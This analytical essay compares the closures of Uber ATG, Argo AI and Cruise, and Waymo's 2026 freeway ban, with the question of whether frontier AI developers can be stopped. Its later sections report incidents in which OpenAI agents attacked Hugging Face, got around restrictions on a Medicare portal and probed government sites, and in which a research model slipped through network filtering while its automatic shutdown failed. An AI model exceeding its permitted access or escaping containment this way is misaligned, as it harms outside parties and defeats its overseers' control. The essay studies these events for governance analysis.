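Waymo publishes these figures about itself, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile. IIHS counted 64 of them in about 50 million driverless miles, according to Carrier Management (2026).

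The results varied widely by city: Waymo's rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco, but for crashes with injuries. Both results can be right if Waymo's cars still have a fair number of minor crashes there.

IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available. It concluded that the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement.

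Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, because its human figures come from surface streets. A passenger could reasonably rely on the 95% figure for a trip across town, but it is not evidence of how the cars handle a closed freeway lane.

### Zoox and Tesla

Amazon is one of two other large American companies that have kept their robotaxi efforts going. It bought Zoox in 2020, the year Uber sold ATG, and funded it for about five years before Zoox opened to the public in Las Vegas. Zoox's vehicle is a box-shaped shuttle without a steering wheel, like the Origin, which GM abandoned.

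Tesla started a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car. It also sells driver assistance to its car buyers, so some of its development work brings in money whether or not the robotaxis succeed. Ford and GM chose driver assistance instead of robotaxis, while Tesla is pursuing both.

Both companies are far behind Waymo in driverless service, yet their owners have gone on paying.

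### California bars Waymo from freeways

*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo tested on California freeways for years before it began offering the public freeway rides there in November 2025. On May 18, 2026, Waymo cars drove into active work zones on Bay Area freeways, and the company paused freeway rides in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Its recall report described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed freeway work zones. Waymo updated the software and resumed freeway rides in late July.

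The fix did not prevent further incidents, which Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which police hold back the traffic behind them. A widely shared video shows an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

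On November 11, the DMV restricted Waymo's driverless deployment and testing permits. The restriction bars driverless Waymos from every freeway in the state. The DMV said Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. The DMV had already restricted Waymo after the May incidents, and the company had taken corrective action, but the incursions continued.

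The public learned about the order on November 17. By then Waymo had also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, its other markets, which the DMV had not required. Its service on surface streets continued everywhere, and it could still test on freeways with a trained specialist at the wheel.

Waymo's spokesperson stressed that the Route 101 incident had involved no injuries or collisions, which is relevant to how much harm the cars had done. The company also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", but this is hard to accept because Waymo itself had reported more than a dozen incursions by June and more happened after the recall.

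To get the restriction lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operating conditions, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV will review the evidence and has set no timetable for a decision. The freeway pause was still in place on November 20, when *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S.* (Anderson, 2026) appeared, and neither Waymo nor the DMV had announced an end to it. The pause's status in early December is unconfirmed.

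### How the order differs from Cruise's suspension

| | Cruise, October 2023 | Waymo, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All driverless operation in California | Driverless operation on California freeways |
| Injury | A pedestrian seriously hurt | None in the Route 101 closure; none reported on Interstate 280 |
| Disclosure | DMV accused Cruise of misrepresentation | No published accusation of this kind |
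| Company's response | Stopped all driving nationwide | Paused freeway rides nationwide |
| Parent's response | GM cut spending, then stopped funding robotaxis | No announced change at Alphabet |

Some of the difference in scope comes from the April 2026 rules, which let the DMV restrict part of a service. The California State Assembly says a company can ask the DMV to lift such a restriction by submitting data on how it has corrected the problem. Under the old rules, the DMV could only have stopped all of Waymo's driverless cars in California or asked the company to stay off freeways.

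The new rules would probably not have saved Cruise, though. Waymo's fault was tied to a type of road, so the DMV could remove the danger by barring its cars from those roads. Cruise's car had failed to recognize that a person was underneath it, which could happen on any street. The DMV had also stopped trusting Cruise's reports, which it would have needed to supervise a partial restriction. Waymo had described its earlier incursions in a federal recall report, and video of the Interstate 280 incident was public.

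Cruise and Waymo both extended a California order to the rest of the country, but Cruise's business suffered much more. Cruise stopped all its driverless rides and had nothing to show investors for the next year. Waymo lost part of its service in five markets, and some of its riders may face longer trips, but it still collects fares and gathers driving data in all 15 cities.

Alphabet's lack of response so far is weak evidence, because only a few weeks have passed since the DMV restricted Waymo. GM took more than a year after the suspension to abandon Cruise's robotaxis.

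### Three explanations

**Crashes and regulators explain Cruise's closure better than ATG's or Argo's.** GM gave up before Cruise could restore the service it had lost. The explanation is weak for ATG, which attracted new investors after the Tempe crash, and weakest for Argo, which closed without a known serious crash or an order against it.

Waymo's experience suggests that the size of an interruption matters more than whether one happens. Its cars have been in about 180 crashes that injured someone, often because another driver was at fault, and it has had to stop freeway rides twice in 2026, but none of these events has forced it to suspend its whole service.

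**The owners lacked patience or money.** Ford, GM and even Uber, the financially weakest of the parents, could all have paid for at least another year, so a literal lack of money explains little.

Impatience is a better explanation, but it can be circular if the only evidence for it is that the owner quit. It explains a closure only if the venture was making good progress at the time. Argo fits best. Its owners closed it five months after it began driving without safety drivers, and Ford said it did not want to wait five or more years for a profitable business. Amazon waited about five years for Zoox just to open to the public.

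Of the three closures, Cruise's is the hardest to explain by an impatient owner. GM owned Cruise for more than eight years, spent over $10 billion on it and kept funding it for a year after it lost its driverless service. GM may still have been wrong to leave, but it was not especially impatient.

One explanation is that the ventures were technically behind and would have lost anyway. This fits ATG well, because after five years its cars still needed safety drivers and its engineers were struggling to replace their software platform. Argo is harder to judge because it never published how often its safety drivers had to take over.

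Cruise again fits this explanation worst, because it was one of the few companies that had sold driverless rides to the public. Waymo was giving only 10,000 rides a week in the spring of 2023, so it built most of its present lead in ridership after Cruise stopped offering rides.

Some evidence suggests that Cruise's cars were less safe than Waymo's. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had been in seven crashes that injured pedestrians, about one for every 39 million driverless miles, while Cruise's had been in one in about 5 million. But one crash is far too few to establish a rate, and a human driver had knocked the woman into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car then dragged her, which is better evidence because it exposed specific software faults, although Cruise soon wrote an update to prevent a repeat.

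The claim that Uber ATG, Argo AI and Cruise would have lost anyway is much stronger than the claim that they were behind. It would be true only if the market had room for just one or two companies, or if companies that fall behind could not catch up. Zoox and Tesla are both well behind Waymo and still operate. A venture in second or third place can survive for a long time if its owner is willing to keep funding it.

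The second explanation fits all three cases best, because in each the owner decided that further funding was not worthwhile. But the reasons for those decisions come from the other two explanations. ATG's slow progress gave Uber little reason to pay for another round. Argo's work was going better, but a profitable business was too far off for Ford, and no other investor would share the cost. Cruise lost its working service after the crash and the suspension, just as GM was being asked for more money. Waymo has probably needed more money than any of them, but it has been able to show investors a growing service whenever it asked for funding.

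### The limits of three cases

The comparison covers seven factors but only three closures, so several combinations of causes fit equally well. For example, Argo might have survived with one owner instead of two, or that owner might have closed it for the same reasons Ford gave. There is no way to tell which, because no other venture matches Argo in everything except ownership.

The factors also affected one another, so a table with a separate row for each makes them look more independent than they were. ATG's crash slowed its testing, which left it with less to show investors. Waymo's progress attracts money, which pays for more cars and further progress.

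Some of the apparent difference between the companies may also be due to timing. Uber sold ATG during a pandemic, and Ford sought buyers for Argo during a funding slump in 2022. Waymo raised its $16 billion in 2026, when investors were eager to put money into AI.

These three companies were also unusually large, well known and well funded. Many smaller developers have left the field with much less attention. The California State Assembly counts 36 companies with permits to test with a safety driver in the state, down from a peak of 58. A study of all those departures might well rank the causes differently, since small companies seldom have a rich parent company and may run out of cash.

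## Do the closures show that private AI efforts can be stopped?

The three closures suggest an argument about AI in general:

1. ATG, Argo and Cruise were large private AI efforts.
2. Owners, investors and permit authorities ended them by ordinary means.
3. The same means reach today's frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.
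4. So someone can stop those developers too.

The first premise is true, the second is true in a limited sense, and the third is mostly false. The conclusion might still be true for other reasons.

The answer also depends on who counts as "someone". If the owner counts, the conclusion is almost trivial, since any owner can close its own company. People who worry about AI usually want to know whether a government or a group of investors could stop a developer that wanted to continue. Arizona and California stopped two fleets in this way, but Uber, Ford, Volkswagen and GM all chose to give up their ventures.

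### Arguments from other technologies

Nobody prominent seems to have used the robotaxi closures to argue that private AI efforts can be stopped, but several writers have made a similar argument from other technologies. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, lists valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear energy, human cloning and geoengineering. One example is a ban on human trials of strep A vaccines that lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing 500,000 people a year. Grace concludes that people make real choices about technology and that the economic forces behind it are weaker than most assume. The list, published two months after Argo closed, does not include robotaxis.

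Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people have often delayed or abandoned promising technologies that many had considered inevitable. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, including some technologies that developers built and then gave up, but says many cases still need much more analysis. *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025) calls past restraint an "existence proof" that nobody has to build artificial general intelligence.

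Cruise alone shows that a private AI effort can end even after its owner has spent $10 billion on it. But a list of abandoned projects can't show how often such projects end, because it leaves out the ones that survived. Waymo, Zoox and Tesla faced many of the same difficulties and are still running robotaxis.

Missy Cummings, an automation expert who has worked at the federal highway safety agency, draws lessons for AI from self-driving cars. The five lessons in her *Deploying AI* are about how the technology fails. For example, human errors in coding replace human errors in driving, and failures can be surprising. The lessons support the first premise, which treats robotaxis as a guide to other AI, but they offer little evidence about whether anyone can stop the companies.

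Scale weakens the first premise, however. Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 alone was about five times what GM spent on Cruise in more than eight years. The three ventures were large for their time, but their closures are weak evidence about whether efforts on Alphabet's scale can be stopped.

### Rivals that carried on

The owners ended three ventures but not the industry, so the closures did almost nothing to keep driverless technology from existing. After Cruise lost its permits, passengers in San Francisco could still get a driverless ride from Waymo.

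*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulators can prevent an innovation much more easily than they can prevent its spread, because other countries can copy a technology once it exists. By the time GM gave up, Waymo had already shown that a driverless taxi service was possible, so the closures also came too late to test whether the innovation itself could be prevented.

Still, stopping one dangerous operator can be worthwhile. Grace calls it a bad mental habit to treat a regulation as worthless unless it obstructs every dangerous project. Cruise's whole fleet, for example, had the fault behind the dragging, and taking the cars off the road removed that danger regardless of what Waymo did.

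How far this applies to other AI depends on the type of harm. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance per year of causing a serious accident with their own systems. Together they would cause an average of 0.10 accidents a year, and closing one would cut that by a fifth, to 0.08. This is roughly the situation with robotaxis.

If the danger is that somebody eventually builds an AI system nobody can control, closing a leading developer that is six months ahead delays that danger by about six months. The delay is longer if the other developers had been copying the leader, and shorter if the leader's engineers go to work for them. The robotaxi closures are discouraging on this point because many of the engineers stayed in the field.

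Maas also considers the objection that competition would defeat efforts to restrain AI. According to Verfassungsblog, many people dismiss proposals to hold back advanced AI because military and economic rivalry gives developers strong reasons to continue, even at some risk. Some also think that state programs are harder to end than private ones. The closures of Uber ATG, Argo AI and Cruise cannot show whether this is true, because all three were private efforts.

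### Stopping something that makes money

All three ventures were losing money when their owners gave them up, so it's unclear what the closures imply about a profitable effort. A simple model of the owner's decision helps here. Let *V* be the value the owner expects from continuing, *C* the further cost, and *A* what the same resources would earn elsewhere. Let *H* be the part of the harm to other people that regulators, courts or customers make the owner pay for. The owner stops when:

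*H* > *V* − *C* − *A*

For Ford, the right side was already negative in 2022 because any profit was too far off, so it would have closed Argo even with *H* at zero. At Cruise, *H* was substantial, because the company lost its driverless service as a result of the crash and the suspension. But GM also faced years of further spending, and it isn't clear that *H* alone would have been enough to make it close Cruise.

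Continuing might be worth tens of billions of dollars to a developer with a very profitable product. The closures are not evidence that an authority could or would impose a cost that large.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone expected substantial value from a technology but gave it up over harms that would not directly affect them. Most exits of this kind don't meet that test. Uber and Ford don't qualify because they left to save their own money, and GM probably doesn't either.

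The California DMV's role in the Cruise case is more relevant. By suspending Cruise's permits, it made an injury to a stranger a business problem for GM. An owner that doesn't care about a harm may still respond to losing a permit. This is the best evidence in the three cases that outsiders can influence such decisions.

AI projects often end for business reasons. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) reviews academic and industry literature, then examines real cases from an incident database and a survey of practitioners. It sorts the reasons for abandoning AI into six groups: ethical concerns, feedback from the people affected, difficulties in development, organizational dynamics, limited resources, and legal concerns. In the real cases, organizations often had reasons unrelated to ethics. The reasons listed in the paper include a development timeline that is too long,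 changing priorities, and cheaper outsourcing, which together describe Ford's decision on Argo well.

That makes the robotaxi closures less unusual, but it doesn't give outsiders a way to cause one, because a company decides when its own priorities change. Chappidi and Singh also discuss an earlier study, by Johnson and colleagues, of 40 public cases in which organizations abandoned an algorithm. Most of those systems were already in use and had caused harm or seemed likely to, and the study describes how campaigns against them unfolded. Those campaigns are closer to what people who want to stop a developer have in mind.

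### How frontier AI developers differ

The third premise holds only if frontier AI developers are about as exposed to owners, investors and permit authorities as the robotaxi ventures were. The two groups differ in several ways.

| | Robotaxi ventures | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | On a known street, often on video | May be spread over many people or appear late |
| Permission | State permits to drive and to charge fares | No permit needed to train a model |
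| Revenue | Small compared with costs | Large, from paying customers |
| Funding | Mostly from one or two parent companies | Several large investors, or a parent for which AI is a core business |

**Permits.** One DMV order could remove all of Cruise's driverless cars from California's roads. Frontier developers train their models in data centers, and American law doesn't require them to get a permit first. The main state laws instead require disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report such incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's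 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

New York's law lets the state fine an AI developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers. Cruise's penalties were similarly small, but California could also take away its permits.

The developers have set up their own checks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that their policies include conditions for halting development. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) goes further and says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model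 by rewarding successful attempts.) These checks may be strict, but the company both sets them and decides whether it has passed, whereas Cruise could not issue its own deployment permit.

OpenAI itself considers this arrangement inadequate. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote that the laboratories "largely set their own rules" and asked Congress for mandatory safety requirements. The requirements would cover only the handful of companies developing the most capable systems.

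A visible death matters much more when an official already has the power to act on it. Cummings's experience suggests that visible damage alone did not make robotaxis easy to stop. In 2016 she asked a Senate committee to regulate AI in vehicles, weeks before Joshua Brown died in a Tesla running on Autopilot. Neither her request nor his death moved the government to act, she writes in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023), and by then automotive AI in the United States had been linked to at least 25 confirmed deaths. Autopilot is driver assistance, and Tesla did not need the kind of permit that Cruise did.

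The harm from frontier AI is also becoming easier to see. In July 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents ran on experimental OpenAI models, and the attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026). The state adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

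California suspended Cruise 22 days after its crash, even though the company's first reports left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian. But when an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June, the authorities didn't hear about it until September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). If the worst fears about AI are right, a government that waits for visible harm could be too late to respond.

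Unlike ATG and Cruise, OpenAI has had to turn away paying customers. In September 2026, it temporarily stopped taking new customers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro tier because it was short of computing capacity (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). But a developer with large revenue can still spend more than it earns, and it will then run out of money if its investors refuse to provide more.

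Having several funders can make a company safer or more fragile, depending on whether they can replace one another. Suppose each funder has a 30% chance of quitting in a given year, independently of the others. A company with one funder then has a 30% chance of losing its funding that year. If it has two funders and needs both, as Argo did, the chance is 1 − 0.7² = 51%. If it has five funders, any one of which could support it alone, the chance is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%.

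The last figure is far too optimistic for a real AI developer. Few investors could fund one alone, and investors often lose confidence at the same time, as they did when Ford was looking for buyers in 2022. A long slump could therefore shut down a loss-making AI developer, as it did Argo, but nobody could order such a change in the market.

Google's AI work most closely resembles the robotaxi efforts because Alphabet controls and funds it, as it does Waymo. But Google builds AI into its main products, so Alphabet could not drop it as easily as GM dropped Cruise.

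Of the means in the second premise, investors have power over frontier developers, at least those that still need outside money. Owners can close these developers but have much less reason to than the robotaxi companies' owners had. Permit authorities have no power over their training. Frontier developers also depend heavily on specialized chips, and Grace lists restrictions on computing power as one way to slow AI. The closures didn't involve such restrictions, so they provide no evidence about whether restrictions would work.

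### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

A frontier developer has already halted its own training. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the internet address filtering and used it to contact an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, TechSpot reported.

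OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and stopped running them with tools. The company announced the pause several days after it began, just after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident" that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI expected to have to pause again.

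OpenAI later described the pause and its new safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). It also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

The pause is good evidence that halting frontier training is technically possible and that a company can survive it, but poor evidence that anyone else could make OpenAI stop. OpenAI decided what the pause covered, when it began and when it ended, 11 days later. ATG's halt after the Tempe crash also began voluntarily, but Arizona then suspended its testing, so ATG could no longer decide on its own to restart there. No authority took that decision away from OpenAI in September.

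A single company's pause also leaves its rivals free to continue. OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, after the Hugging Face attack, and put its largest planned run on hold. Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026). OpenAI says pausing hurt its competitive position, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

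Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has raised the idea of a voluntary joint pause with rival companies. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* (2026) emphasizes how hard it would be to get all the frontier developers to agree on a pace. Antitrust law is another obstacle. TechSpot reported that Altman's support for a call by Anthropic's chief executive to slow development had helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Uber, Ford and GM needed no agreement with their competitors, because each wanted to leave anyway.

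OpenAI does not want to stop developing AI. Its *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people, but also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The federal government is unlikely to force the company to stop soon. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", Condon reported.

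California is trying to do so through the courts. On November 16, its attorney general sued OpenAI over the escaped agents, seeking an injunction and $2,500 for each proven violation, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). The complaint cites about 700 agents in the July incident. If a court counted each of them as one violation, the penalty for that incident would be:

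700 × $2,500 = $1.75 million

A court might count very differently, but on this basis the fine would be smaller than the $2.1 million Cruise paid in penalties. The injunction matters much more, because OpenAI could not lift it on its own. The state wants the court to require safeguards, which is much less drastic than closing the company. But if the state wins, it will gain some of the power over OpenAI's work that the DMV had over Cruise's cars, without a permit system.
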